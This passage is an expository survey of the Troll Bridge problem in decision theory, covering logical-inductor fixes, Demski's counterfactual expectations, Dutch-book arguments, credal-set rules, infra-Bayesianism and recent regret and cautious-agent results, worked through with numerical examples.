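The enforcer should also grow richer over time. Its opponents sell shares for at most 51 cents each, and each share pays a dollar if the bridge holds. If one attempt in a hundred is exploratory, a share is worth 99 cents on average, so the seller loses an average of at least 48 cents per share.

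The designer's argument that the enforcer will not run out of money depends on several assumptions:

- The market knows nothing about a round's payoff until a proof of that payoff arrives.
- The exploration steps, which come from a pseudorandom sequence, behave as if they were truly random.
- The order in which proofs arrive doesn't favour news of explosions. If reports of safe crossings came much later, a run of reported explosions could bankrupt the enforcer.

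One step in the designer's argument needs a stronger version of gambler's ruin, the classic result that a gambler who keeps playing an unfavourable game eventually goes broke. In the stronger version, a gambler who plays such a game against a much richer opponent will very probably never become as rich as that opponent. The designer was "extremely confident" that this is true, but it remains unproved. The argument also leaves out a small error in how the market balances purchases and sales.

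Even if all this holds, the design doesn't guarantee that the agent always crosses. The designer can bring the probability of crossing as close to 1 as desired by giving the enforcer more money, but the bridge still blows up in exploratory rounds.

The change also makes the market slower to accept proved sentences. A trader that raises its bets quickly enough can profit from the gap between a proved sentence's price and its proper value, so the modified market is not technically a logical inductor. The designer claims that all the good properties in the original paper on logical induction can still be proved for the modified version, which would mean the change does little harm to the agent's beliefs.

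A more serious problem is that a designer has to add the enforcer. The designer here knew that crossing was the right answer, funded a trader to support it, and called the result "horribly hacky". A different designer could fund a trader that supports staying.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects that no principle of good reasoning recommends the looser connection with logic. Tightening that connection looks like an improvement because it removes a small loss in the betting market, but it makes the agent do much worse at the bridge. He thought the approach was worth pursuing but wanted an agent that becomes certain of whatever it proves and still crosses.

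### Separating the two expectations

In Demski's 2021 proposal, the agent has both a conditional and a counterfactual expectation for crossing, and uses the counterfactual one to decide whether to cross. A proof of X must lower the conditional expectation to −10, but it need not change the counterfactual one.

Demski credits Eisenstat with the idea that counterfactual beliefs can be subjective. The laws of probability constrain how a person's probabilities fit together but don't determine how likely rain is. Similarly, a theory of counterfactuals only has to rule out incoherent beliefs about what would happen if the agent crossed, and need not determine which of the remaining beliefs is right. One basic requirement is that if the agent does cross, what it believed would happen must match what happens, so the agent can test the belief by crossing.

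As a proof of concept, Demski considers an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations are both +10 for crossing and 0 for staying.

1. Suppose PA proved X. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10.
2. Its counterfactual expectation could remain at +10, so the agent could still cross because it expected to gain.
3. Crossing would then not show that PA is inconsistent, or that the agent crossed for a dumb reason. The argument can no longer conclude that the bridge blows up.
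4. PA therefore can't use this argument to establish □X → X, and Löb's theorem doesn't deliver X.
5. With no proof of X, the conditional expectation can also stay at +10.

The two expectations differ only in step 1's hypothetical case, which never arises, so they can be equal in every situation the agent meets. Casper likewise summarises the remedy as letting the two kinds of reasoning disagree within a hypothetical but not in the real world.

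### Why the expectations should match in practice

Even if separating the two expectations gets the agent across, Demski argues that they should agree, because someone can take money from an agent whose expectations differ. In the revised version of his argument, a bookmaker sells the agent a bet before it decides and offers to buy the bet back as it decides.

Suppose an agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing is 8, because it keeps its probability that PA is consistent at 0.9. Its conditional expectation is −10, because it accepts the Löbian proof. Just before deciding, it thinks it is equally likely to cross or stay. The bookmaker offers a bet that pays 8 − U if the agent crosses, where U is the utility from the bridge, and nothing if it stays.

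1. Before the decision, the agent values the bet with its ordinary probabilities. It is certain that U will be −10 if it crosses, so the bet would pay 18. It gives crossing a probability of 1/2, which makes the bet worth 9, and it gladly pays 2.
2. When it decides, the agent uses counterfactual expectations. If it crosses, it expects U to be 8 on average, so it expects the bet to pay 0. If it stays, the bet also pays 0.
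3. The bookmaker offers 1 for the bet. Selling looks better than keeping it whichever action the agent takes, so the agent sells.

The agent has paid 2 and received 1, so it loses 1 whatever happens at the bridge. If the conditional expectation were the higher of the two, the bookmaker would reverse the sign of the payment. The bookmaker needs no information that the agent lacks.

Demski argues that the agent has no good reason to change its mind about the bet, because nothing new has happened between the two offers. Even if the agent did learn which action it would take, it would want to sell in either case, and it could have foreseen this before buying. The bet might also influence the choice between crossing and staying, so Demski would make it very small, for example by multiplying its payments by 0.001.

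A more important limit is that the argument requires the agent to give crossing a probability above 0. The loss is also proportional to that probability, as *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version, notes. With the figures above, the bet is worth 18 × P(cross), so an agent that gave itself a one in 10,000 chance of crossing would pay at most 0.0018. The argument is therefore weakest for actions that the agent is almost sure to avoid, which include crossing if the agent has settled on refusing.

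Demski replies that a large disagreement gives a far-sighted agent a reason to try the action, because a single test could improve many later choices if the agent's conditional expectation is right. This holds only when the agent doesn't fear an irreversible disaster.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, also argue that causal decision theory leads agents to give money away. They describe a scenario in which an agent that follows the theory loses money on average from a single choice, and extend it to a sequence of choices that guarantees a loss.

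Casper describes a simple game of this sort. A reliable predictor puts −$1 in the box it expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. The two boxes contain $2 in total, so a causal agent that doesn't know the prediction expects at least one of them to be worth $1 or more. So it keeps playing and loses $1 every time.

### Learning counterfactuals from experience

The Dutch book is a reason to want matching expectations, but it doesn't explain how an agent would come to have them. If the agent computed one from the other, the Löbian proof would work again. Demski wants the agent to learn them separately, so that they converge as evidence accumulates. An agent that crosses many similar bridges and always arrives safely should end up with a high counterfactual expectation for crossing.

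The agent in this proposal is not forced to explore. It experiments only when it thinks the information is worth the risk, so it won't press a button that destroys the world just because it has never pressed it. However, this weakens the guarantee that the agent will learn. Demski thinks the two expectations will converge only if the agent gets good feedback, cares enough about the future and isn't worried about traps.

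He also found that loose rules for counterfactuals can leave false beliefs in place. In his example, a small box contains $1, and a large box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the large box. An agent that takes only the large box and finds $10 may then believe that it would have got $11 by taking both, although the predictor would have foreseen this and left the large box empty. Since the agent never sees the result of the action it didn't take, nothing forces it to give up the belief.

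A possible solution is to base the agent's choices on conditional bets, so that a trader who bets on what happens if the agent crosses gets the money back if it stays. In a standard logical inductor, such a bet consists of two bets, one on "the agent crosses and arrives safely" and one on "the agent stays". A proof that the bridge blows up if the agent crosses makes the first bet worthless, even if the agent never crosses. Demski would bind the two together so that nobody could trade them separately. A trader who relied on the proof would then profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up.

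Demski conceded that this "sounds like a huge hack". It also means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, P(A and B)/P(B), as a rule for the bets that guide action. He had not built a working version of either the bets or the learning rule, and described his post as a snapshot of unfinished work.

### Ignoring a proof

A commenter objected that Demski's agent would have to ignore conclusive evidence. If it has proved that crossing yields −10 but crosses because its counterfactual expectation is higher, then by its own logic that expectation is wrong about the action it is taking. The commenter doubted that such an agent could reason reliably about other actions, and thought that a troll might consider this a dumb reason to cross and blow up the bridge anyway.

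Demski accepted that his agent's expectations don't have to follow its proofs, and called this the sacrifice that solves the problem. If they always had to, the Löbian argument would work. The commenter had proposed a different repair, an agent that can decide to stop thinking when a line of thought looks dangerous. Demski pointed out that this agent would also have to avoid acting on a proof, though unlike his, it would regard the proof as real evidence.

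He also distinguished being wrong in logic from being wrong in reality. A counterfactual expectation has to match what happens when the agent takes the action. If the agent crosses many times and the bridge always holds, its high expectation meets that requirement. If the design works, there is no proof that crossing is bad for the agent to find, partly because the agent would ignore such a proof.

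Demski replied that a troll that punishes departures from proof would be punishing everyone who doesn't reason like an evidential agent. Evidential agents don't cross, so nobody should cross that bridge. The argument about the fifth trigger supports him, because even a program that always crosses would be blown up there. Since no agent can cross safely, an agent loses nothing by not crossing.

Another commenter found a harder case, in which the agent derives its counterfactual expectations from some system of rules and the troll blows up the bridge if that system is inconsistent. If the system resembles PA closely enough, the Löbian proof works inside it, and the agent again refuses to cross. Demski replied that his counterfactuals obey too few rules for the proof to work. But he called the concern serious, since an agent might learn to trust a PA-like system even if its designers had not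 built one in.

Demski conceded that the wrong prior could make the agent in his proposal vulnerable again. In a logical inductor, the prior is the initial distribution of money among the traders, so traders who expect crossing to go badly could keep the agent off the bridge. The commenter complained that an agent which starts out believing that crossing yields −10 may never test the belief, and that Demski had merely written the desired answer into the other agent's prior. Demski had earlier described the more modest aim of making crossing permissible for a rational agent. He had no proposal for showing that the argument against crossing is irrational. Making crossing permissible is still progress by his first test, because he considers a refusal reasonable if it depends on the agent's prior.

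## Rules between the two: limiting the worst case without assuming it

Demski's proposal changes how an agent works out what would happen if it crossed. Other decision theorists have instead studied what an agent should do when it can estimate a risk only roughly. Calculating expected utility requires an exact probability, and plain maximin doesn't use even a rough estimate.

### A range of probabilities

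Suppose a mathematician thinks the chance that PA is inconsistent is between 1 and 20 per cent, and won't be more precise. Her beliefs form a credal set, a set of probability distributions, with one distribution for every p between 0.01 and 0.2. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that someone in her position value each option by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it, then pick the option with the highest value. Economists call this rule maximin expected utility, and philosophers often call it Γ-maximin.

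The expected utility of crossing is 10 − 20p, which falls as p rises, so it is always lowest at the top of her range.

| Range for p | Lowest expected utility of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.1 | 8 | Cross |
| 0.01 to 0.2 | 6 | Cross |
| 0.01 to 0.6 | −2 | Stay |
| 0 to 1 | −10 | Stay |

The rule is ordinary expected utility when p has a single value and plain maximin when p has the full range. With a range between these extremes, the choice depends on the size of the stakes, unlike under plain maximin. For example, if the explosion brings a loss of only a millionth, someone with the range 0.01 to 0.6 values crossing at about 4 and crosses.

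She still has to choose the range. At the original stakes, her decision depends only on whether its upper limit is below 1/2, but PA's record gives her no basis for setting that limit at 0.2 rather than 0.6. One critic of the rule objects that a range wide enough to express real ignorance makes every option look catastrophic, so the agent just chooses the least catastrophic one. That seems right for large losses. If she would lose 9,999,990 in the explosion, she stays unless she can put the upper limit below one in a million.

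A range also doesn't help an agent that uses conditional expectation and accepts the Löbian proof. Crossing then has a value of −10 under every distribution that respects what PA refutes, so the lowest and highest values are the same.

### Two refusals and a sure gain

But the rule can make her refuse a certain gain when she faces both the original bridge and the opposite one, where the troll strikes if PA is consistent. Suppose both bridges are slightly more attractive than before, so that a safe crossing is worth 11 and an explosion is worth −9, and the mathematician's range for p is 0.4 to 0.6. Crossing the original bridge is worth 11 − 20p, which is −1 at worst. Crossing the opposite bridge is worth 20p − 9, also −1 at worst, so she refuses both. Yet if she crossed both (and survived the explosion), she would gain 11 at one and lose 9 at the other, for a total of 2 whether or not PA is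 consistent.

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, gives a similar example for plain maximin, but he doesn't think such examples prove much, because a decision theory that fails in one situation may make up for it in others. Weighing the failures against the successes itself requires a decision theory, so he evaluates each theory by its own standards. A theory is self-undermining if it wouldn't recommend using itself to someone who doesn't yet know which decision she will face.

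The two bridges can be turned into a test of this kind. A fair coin will decide which bridge the mathematician meets, and she chooses her plan before the toss. Staying at either bridge is worth 0. Crossing whichever bridge she meets is worth

½(11 − 20p) + ½(20p − 9) = 1

for every p in her range. Before the toss, then, the rule favours the plan to cross. After the toss, it tells her to stay at whichever bridge she finds. A lecture handout, *choosing from a point of view*, describes this strong form of the failure in terms of proxies: someone who follows the theory would not be happy for anyone else who follows it to choose for her.

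Pettigrew's own test is broader. The person knows only that she will choose between two options whose utilities depend on which of two states is actual, and she treats all combinations of utilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely. He compares Γ-maximin with a rival that maximises expected utility using the midpoint of the probability range. For ranges that start at 0, and for others such as 0.1 to 0.3, the rival has the higher minimum expected utility, so by Γ-maximin's own standard she should use the rival. He concludes that Γ-maximin can't be the correct theory, because using a theory that gives the right answers could never be irrational.

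Plain maximin passes, but for a fairly trivial reason. In the worst decision anyone might face, both options yield 0, so every theory gets 0 and none does better than maximin by maximin's own standard. Pettigrew points out that a theory can also pass by ruling out very little. But a stricter version of maximin, which forbids options that are never better than an alternative and sometimes worse, passes too.

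Whether the argument applies depends on how the person is uncertain about her next decision. In the example with two bridges, the conflict arises if the chance of meeting the original bridge is between 1/4 and 3/4. Outside those limits, staying is also the better plan in advance. The conflict also disappears if she has no probabilities at all for which bridge she will meet, since the worst case is then a single bridge worth −1. The published version of the argument, in *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025), therefore claims that Γ-maximin undermines itself for *certain* ways of being uncertain about the decision ahead.

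Pettigrew's argument has another limit that matters more in the Troll Bridge problem. He shows that expected utility recommends itself when the states are independent of the option chosen, but he leaves open whether its evidential and causal versions do too. The Löbian proof puts that independence in doubt, so his argument does not by itself give a reason to prefer expected utility in this problem.

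The 2025 paper is also less critical than the 2023 draft of more permissive rules for credal sets. One such rule, E-admissibility, allows any option that is best according to at least one distribution in the set. It allows the mathematician to stay at the original bridge, which is best if p is above 0.55, and to stay at the opposite bridge, which is best if p is below 0.45. But no single p supports staying at both. Pettigrew and colleagues show that, in general, E-admissibility rejects a plan whose choices don't all fit one probability. The rule therefore doesn't undermine itself in the strong sense, but anyone who follows it has to coordinate her choices, and the 2025 paper questions how much she then differs from someone who picks a probability and maximises expected utility.

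### A budget for losses

An agent can also act on its best estimate while capping how far its guaranteed average payoff may fall below the best guarantee available. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, developed this approach for players who try to predict their opponents. A player who predicts correctly can win far more than she would with the minimax strategy, but an opponent who works out her prediction can make her lose badly. McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is at most ε below the game's safe value, whatever the opponent does.

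The agent can guarantee the safe value of 0 by staying off the bridge. If it crosses with probability q, its average payoff when PA is inconsistent is −10q, so with ε = 1 it may cross with probability at most 0.1. If it estimates p at 0.01, it crosses with probability 0.1 and expects 0.98, a tenth of what it would expect from crossing with certainty. If its estimate is above 1/2, it stays. The cap applies only to the average, so the agent can still lose 10 on a single crossing.

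For repeated games, McCracken and Bowling let the budget change. After each round the player adds her expected gain relative to the safe value, or subtracts her expected loss, and also adds a small allowance that shrinks over time. In effect she may gamble with her winnings. Take an allowance of 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. If the bridge is safe and the agent's estimate favours crossing, the first four rounds go like this:

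| Round | Budget ε | Probability of crossing | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 0.53 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 10.92 | 1 | 10 |

If the bridge fails every time and the agent keeps favouring it, the budget is just the current allowance. The agent's expected loss totals about 2.9 over ten rounds and 7.5 over a thousand, the latter averaging less than a hundredth per round. McCracken and Bowling prove that, in general, the player's long-run average is at least the safe value, however bad her predictions.

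The method was tested on rock-paper-scissors, using 24 programs from an international competition, all of which try to predict their opponents. Each program played 1,000 games against every other entrant, in 50 tournaments. With the safety budget, 15 of the 24 scored significantly higher and four scored lower, though not significantly. Every program finished above the safe value of 0, although five had been below it without the budget. Playing at random, the minimax strategy, came 20th of 25 when the other programs played without the budget, so insisting on the full guarantee meant giving up points that most programs could win against these opponents.

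In rock-paper-scissors, a player sees her opponent's hand in every round, whatever she played, but an agent that stays off the bridge doesn't find out whether the bridge would have held. In most early rounds, it therefore couldn't update its budget by this method. Payoffs in games like rock-paper-scissors also depend only on which actions the players take, not on how they picked them. The method fails against a troll that blows up the bridge whenever a random device made the decision, a close relative of the troll that punishes exploration. Crossing with probability 0.1 then yields −1 on average whether or not PA is consistent, which is worse than staying.

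### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have built credal sets into a theory of learning, which they call infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian agent considers complete descriptions of its environment and gives each one a probability. An agent smaller than the world it lives in can't consider the true description, because that description would have to include the agent itself. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe only part of the environment. For example, "crossing fails at most one time in five" covers every environment where that holds, whatever else is true there. For each hypothesis, the agent takes a plan's value in the worst environment the hypothesis covers. It then averages these values over its hypotheses using ordinary probabilities.

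Suppose the agent gives 90 per cent to the hypothesis that p is between 0.01 and 0.2, and 10 per cent to the hypothesis that the troll may do anything. Crossing is worth 6 at worst under the narrow hypothesis and −10 under the open one, so its value is

0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4,

and the agent crosses. For a single choice this is the same as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a range of 0.009 to 0.28, because averaging the hypotheses produces one larger credal set.

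A familiar objection to any worst-case theory is that nobody lives this way. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but she doesn't plan her day around it. Kosoy's reply is that an infra-Bayesian agent needn't either. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and experience can support that hypothesis. The theory assumes the worst only about what the agent has no way of knowing. Kosoy compares this, informally, to reasoning about the worst model of a logical theory, which secures every gain that the agent could prove. (The proof-based agent at the bridge does the same with the models of PA.)

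A related worry is that disaster may strike whatever the agent does. If a meteor might hit both the bridge and the bank, crossing and staying have the same worst case. The hypothesis lowers both values equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It could still matter if some action, such as phoning one's family, were slightly better when disaster strikes. But a hypothesis with a small weight changes the choice only if that action gives up little value when the disaster doesn't happen.

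The reply works less well for the troll, because it is unclear whether PA's consistency is unknown or unknowable. An agent that reasons only in PA can never prove it, so on Kosoy's analogy with logic the agent acts on the worst model and doesn't cross. An agent with a hypothesis that limits p may cross. The theory doesn't specify which hypotheses the agent should start with, but it does make their starting weights less important when the agent can learn. For a single crossing, the narrow hypothesis above needs a weight of more than 5/8. Over ten rounds with a fixed trigger, the plan "cross, and continue if safe" is worth at least 78 under that hypothesis and at worst −10 under the open one, so a weight of 12 per cent on the narrow hypothesis is enough.

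Infra-Bayesianism also updates on evidence differently from the usual treatment of credal sets. When the agent observes something, it records, for each distribution, the expected utility from the observations that didn't occur. It also doesn't rescale each distribution's probabilities to add up to 1, so a distribution under which the evidence had a 1 per cent chance has a fiftieth of the weight of one under which it had a 50 per cent chance.

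This resolves the conflict between the two bridges. Suppose the coin sends the agent to the original bridge. The agent still counts the half of its plan that concerned the opposite bridge, worth ½(20p − 9). With that included, crossing is worth 1 for every p, while staying falls to −0.5 when p is 0.4, so the agent crosses, as it had planned. Kosoy and Appel prove that under their update rule, a plan that looks best in advance always still looks best when the time comes. The drawback is that the agent crosses a bridge worth −1 at worst for the sake of another bridge that it now knows it won't meet. Someone who thinks that only the possibilities that remain open should count will find this odd, and may prefer to accept the inconsistency.

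### Environments that respond to a policy

The theory needs one more device for problems in which something predicts the agent. In Demski's two-box problem, a perfect predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small one. The agent can easily describe an environment where the prediction is already fixed, but has more difficulty specifying that the prediction always matches what it does. Kosoy and Appel put every possible prediction into one hypothesis and add a fictional rule that gives the agent infinite utility if the prediction is wrong. They call this the Nirvana trick. Because the agent considers only the worst case, it never counts on a wrong prediction.

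| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the large box | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Take both | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes only the large box and gets $10. One of the theory's developers has since reported that the trick, which looked like a hack at first, follows naturally once the mathematics is set up well.

The same method works for a troll that judges the agent's whole policy. Suppose the troll flies a red or a green flag with equal probability, and mines the bridge if it predicts that the agent would cross under a red flag. An agent that always crosses gets −10 in the worst case, and one that never crosses gets 0. One that crosses only under a green flag gets 5 on average, because the environments in which the troll mispredicts its policy end in Nirvana. The agent therefore chooses this last policy, and the troll doesn't mine the bridge.

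Unlike an ordinary hazard, this troll reacts to what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. But it treats any two agents with the same policy alike. A troll that responds to the agent's reasons for crossing may treat two such agents differently, and the Nirvana trick does not cover that case.

A reader of Kosoy and Appel's work suggested that an agent could assume the best case instead of the worst and receive infinitely negative utility for wrong predictions. Kosoy agreed that this agent would behave the same way in problems like the one with the boxes, but she keeps the worst case because it provides a guarantee that best-case reasoning lacks. If a hypothesis is true and the agent can learn it, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the utility guaranteed under that hypothesis. She adds that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function.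 At the bridge, this only means subtracting the best available utility in each column of the table before looking for the worst case.

### Whether the theory must respect logic

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski doubted that infra-Bayesianism could shed light on Troll Bridge. He thought that an agent has to "respect logic" to solve the problem in a meaningful way, and that infra-Bayesian agents don't respect it. Kosoy asked in the comments for a concrete case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason.

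Demski had none, and said he wasn't claiming that one existed. He used "respecting logic" to mean giving probability 1 to whatever the agent can prove, or at least to whatever has a reasonably short proof, and probability 0 to contradictions. The Löbian argument needs an agent like that, so his point was that the problem is hard to *pose* for an infra-Bayesian agent. The obvious translation for a learning agent is a troll that punishes exploration, but he considers that too different from the original to be interesting.

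Demski sees this as partly good news for infra-Bayesianism. He finds it plausible that infra-Bayesian agents, like other learners, would handle Troll Bridge perfectly well, because they eventually discard hypotheses that lead them to do badly. But he also wants an explanation. He expects a very capable learner to reason logically somewhere inside, even if logic isn't explicitly part of its learning algorithm, and a theory that leaves logic out can't explain how that reasoning avoids the Löbian trap. He would call this an important question for anyone interested in counterfactuals, though he didn't argue that an agent is defective if it fails to respect logic.

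Kosoy could bring mathematics in through a variant she calls Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent can run computations and treat their results as observations. Such an agent could find the Löbian proof. Whether it then stayed off the bridge would presumably depend on how much weight it gave to the hypothesis that whatever PA proves about its crossings comes true, and a few safe crossings would count against that hypothesis. But nobody worked this out in the exchange. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the logic of provability and necessity, and said she didn't know what would result.

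Demski suspected that a broader theory contains both infra-Bayesianism and logical induction. A logical inductor's market has one price for each sentence, whereas someone with a credal set has two, one for buying and one for selling. The mathematician whose range is 0.01 to 0.2 would pay at most 1 cent for a ticket worth a dollar if PA is inconsistent, and would sell one for no less than 20 cents. A market with such a gap might combine the two theories, but Demski didn't know what the formal version would look like. Nobody appears to have published one since, or to have published an analysis of how an infra-Bayesian agent that respects logic would do at the bridge.

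### What recent theorems guarantee

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) advances the learning side of the theory. It considers an agent that acts for T rounds and receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each. A model assigns to every action a set of probability distributions over what the agent may observe. In each round, nature can pick any distribution from the set for the agent's action, even adversarially and with full knowledge of the past. The model is true if nature always picks from these sets.

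On this scale an explosion is worth 0, staying 0.5 and a safe crossing 1. Under the model "crossing fails with a chance of at most 20 per cent", the maximin value is 0.8 per round, which the agent could secure by always crossing. The agent's regret over T rounds is how far its expected total falls short of T times that value. Appel and Kosoy show when an algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round goes to zero. In two families of problems they get growth proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many rounds then means about ten times the regret, or a tenth of the shortfall per round.

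Several models can be true at once, and the guarantee holds for each of them. If crossing never fails more than 1 per cent of the time, and the agent's list includes a model with that limit, the agent's average will approach at least 0.99. The agent therefore plans for the worst case but does better when conditions are milder. Its forecasts come from a kind of prediction market, in which each model has a bettor backing it and a pessimistic bettor makes money whenever the forecasts are too optimistic.

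The guarantee holds only if at least one model on the list is true, which is a much weaker requirement than an exact description of the environment. The agent must also know how rewards depend on what it does and sees. The same limits on nature must apply in every round, so the agent has to be able to recover from a bad one. If the first explosion destroyed the bridge for good, "crossing fails at most 20 per cent of the time" would be false from then on. A round can be a long episode with lasting effects inside it, as long as everything resets at the end. The general algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

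These results do cover the original troll. If PA is consistent, the model "crossing always yields 1" is true, and an agent with low regret ends up crossing nearly all the time. The agent never consults a proof, so the Löbian argument doesn't apply to it. Demski predicted much the same thing, that a learner would cope with the bridge without explaining how a logical reasoner should.

Punishment for bad reasons is harder to model in Appel and Kosoy's framework, because nature's response depends on the history and the current action, not on how the agent reached its decision. A troll that punishes exploratory crossings looks from the outside like a bridge that fails more often when a crossing is more likely to be exploratory. Early on, the bridge may fail on nearly every crossing. A model that permits any result when the agent crosses still covers this troll, but its maximin value is 0.5, so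 it guarantees the agent no more than staying would.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes an agent cautious without using credal sets. The agent maximises expected reward under a single prior that covers every environment a program can describe. It is cautious because it believes rewards can be as low as −L, where L is large, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it regularly receives good rewards, it believes it could lose far more than it could gain by trying anything new.

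Suppose L is 999 and the agent has always stayed off the bridge and collected 0.9. If it gives probability p to crossing bringing −999 from then on, and otherwise expects 1, crossing is worth 1 − 1,000p. It refuses to cross if p is above one in ten thousand. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser that considered a very bad outcome possible would do the same, so the caution comes from the size of the possible loss.

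An agent like this might never try anything, so Ebtekar and Cohen give it mentors, which may be people or trusted programs. At random moments a mentor takes over for a while. The chance of this is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000. A mentor also takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. The paper proves two things about the combination:

- The agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but a vanishing share of steps. This assumes that the true environment is in the prior and never gives negative rewards.
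- If L is large enough, the agent's own optimising never brings about a given simple event before a mentor has done so. "Simple" means that a short program can recognise the event. Each extra bit in the program doubles the L required.

Stepping onto a bridge is presumably a simple event, so with a large L the agent waits for a mentor to cross first. It may still not cross after that, because the bound loosens only gradually as crossings accumulate. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If no mentor ever crosses, the agent won't use even a sound bridge. The safety result also depends on how good the mentors are, and no computer could run the agent as defined.

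The proof also doesn't cover a troll that cares about reasons. The environment again receives only actions and their history, and the events the agent avoids are defined by conditions on that history. "Crossing for a dumb reason" isn't such a condition unless the reason affects what the agent does. If a troll blew up the bridge whenever a mentor's random turn led to a crossing, it would spoil the crossings the agent is supposed to learn from, and the agent would conclude, correctly given its experience, that the bridge was dangerous. A troll that worked out the agent's reasoning might not be in the prior at all, since the prior contains only environments that a program can describe, and no program can compute what this agent will do.
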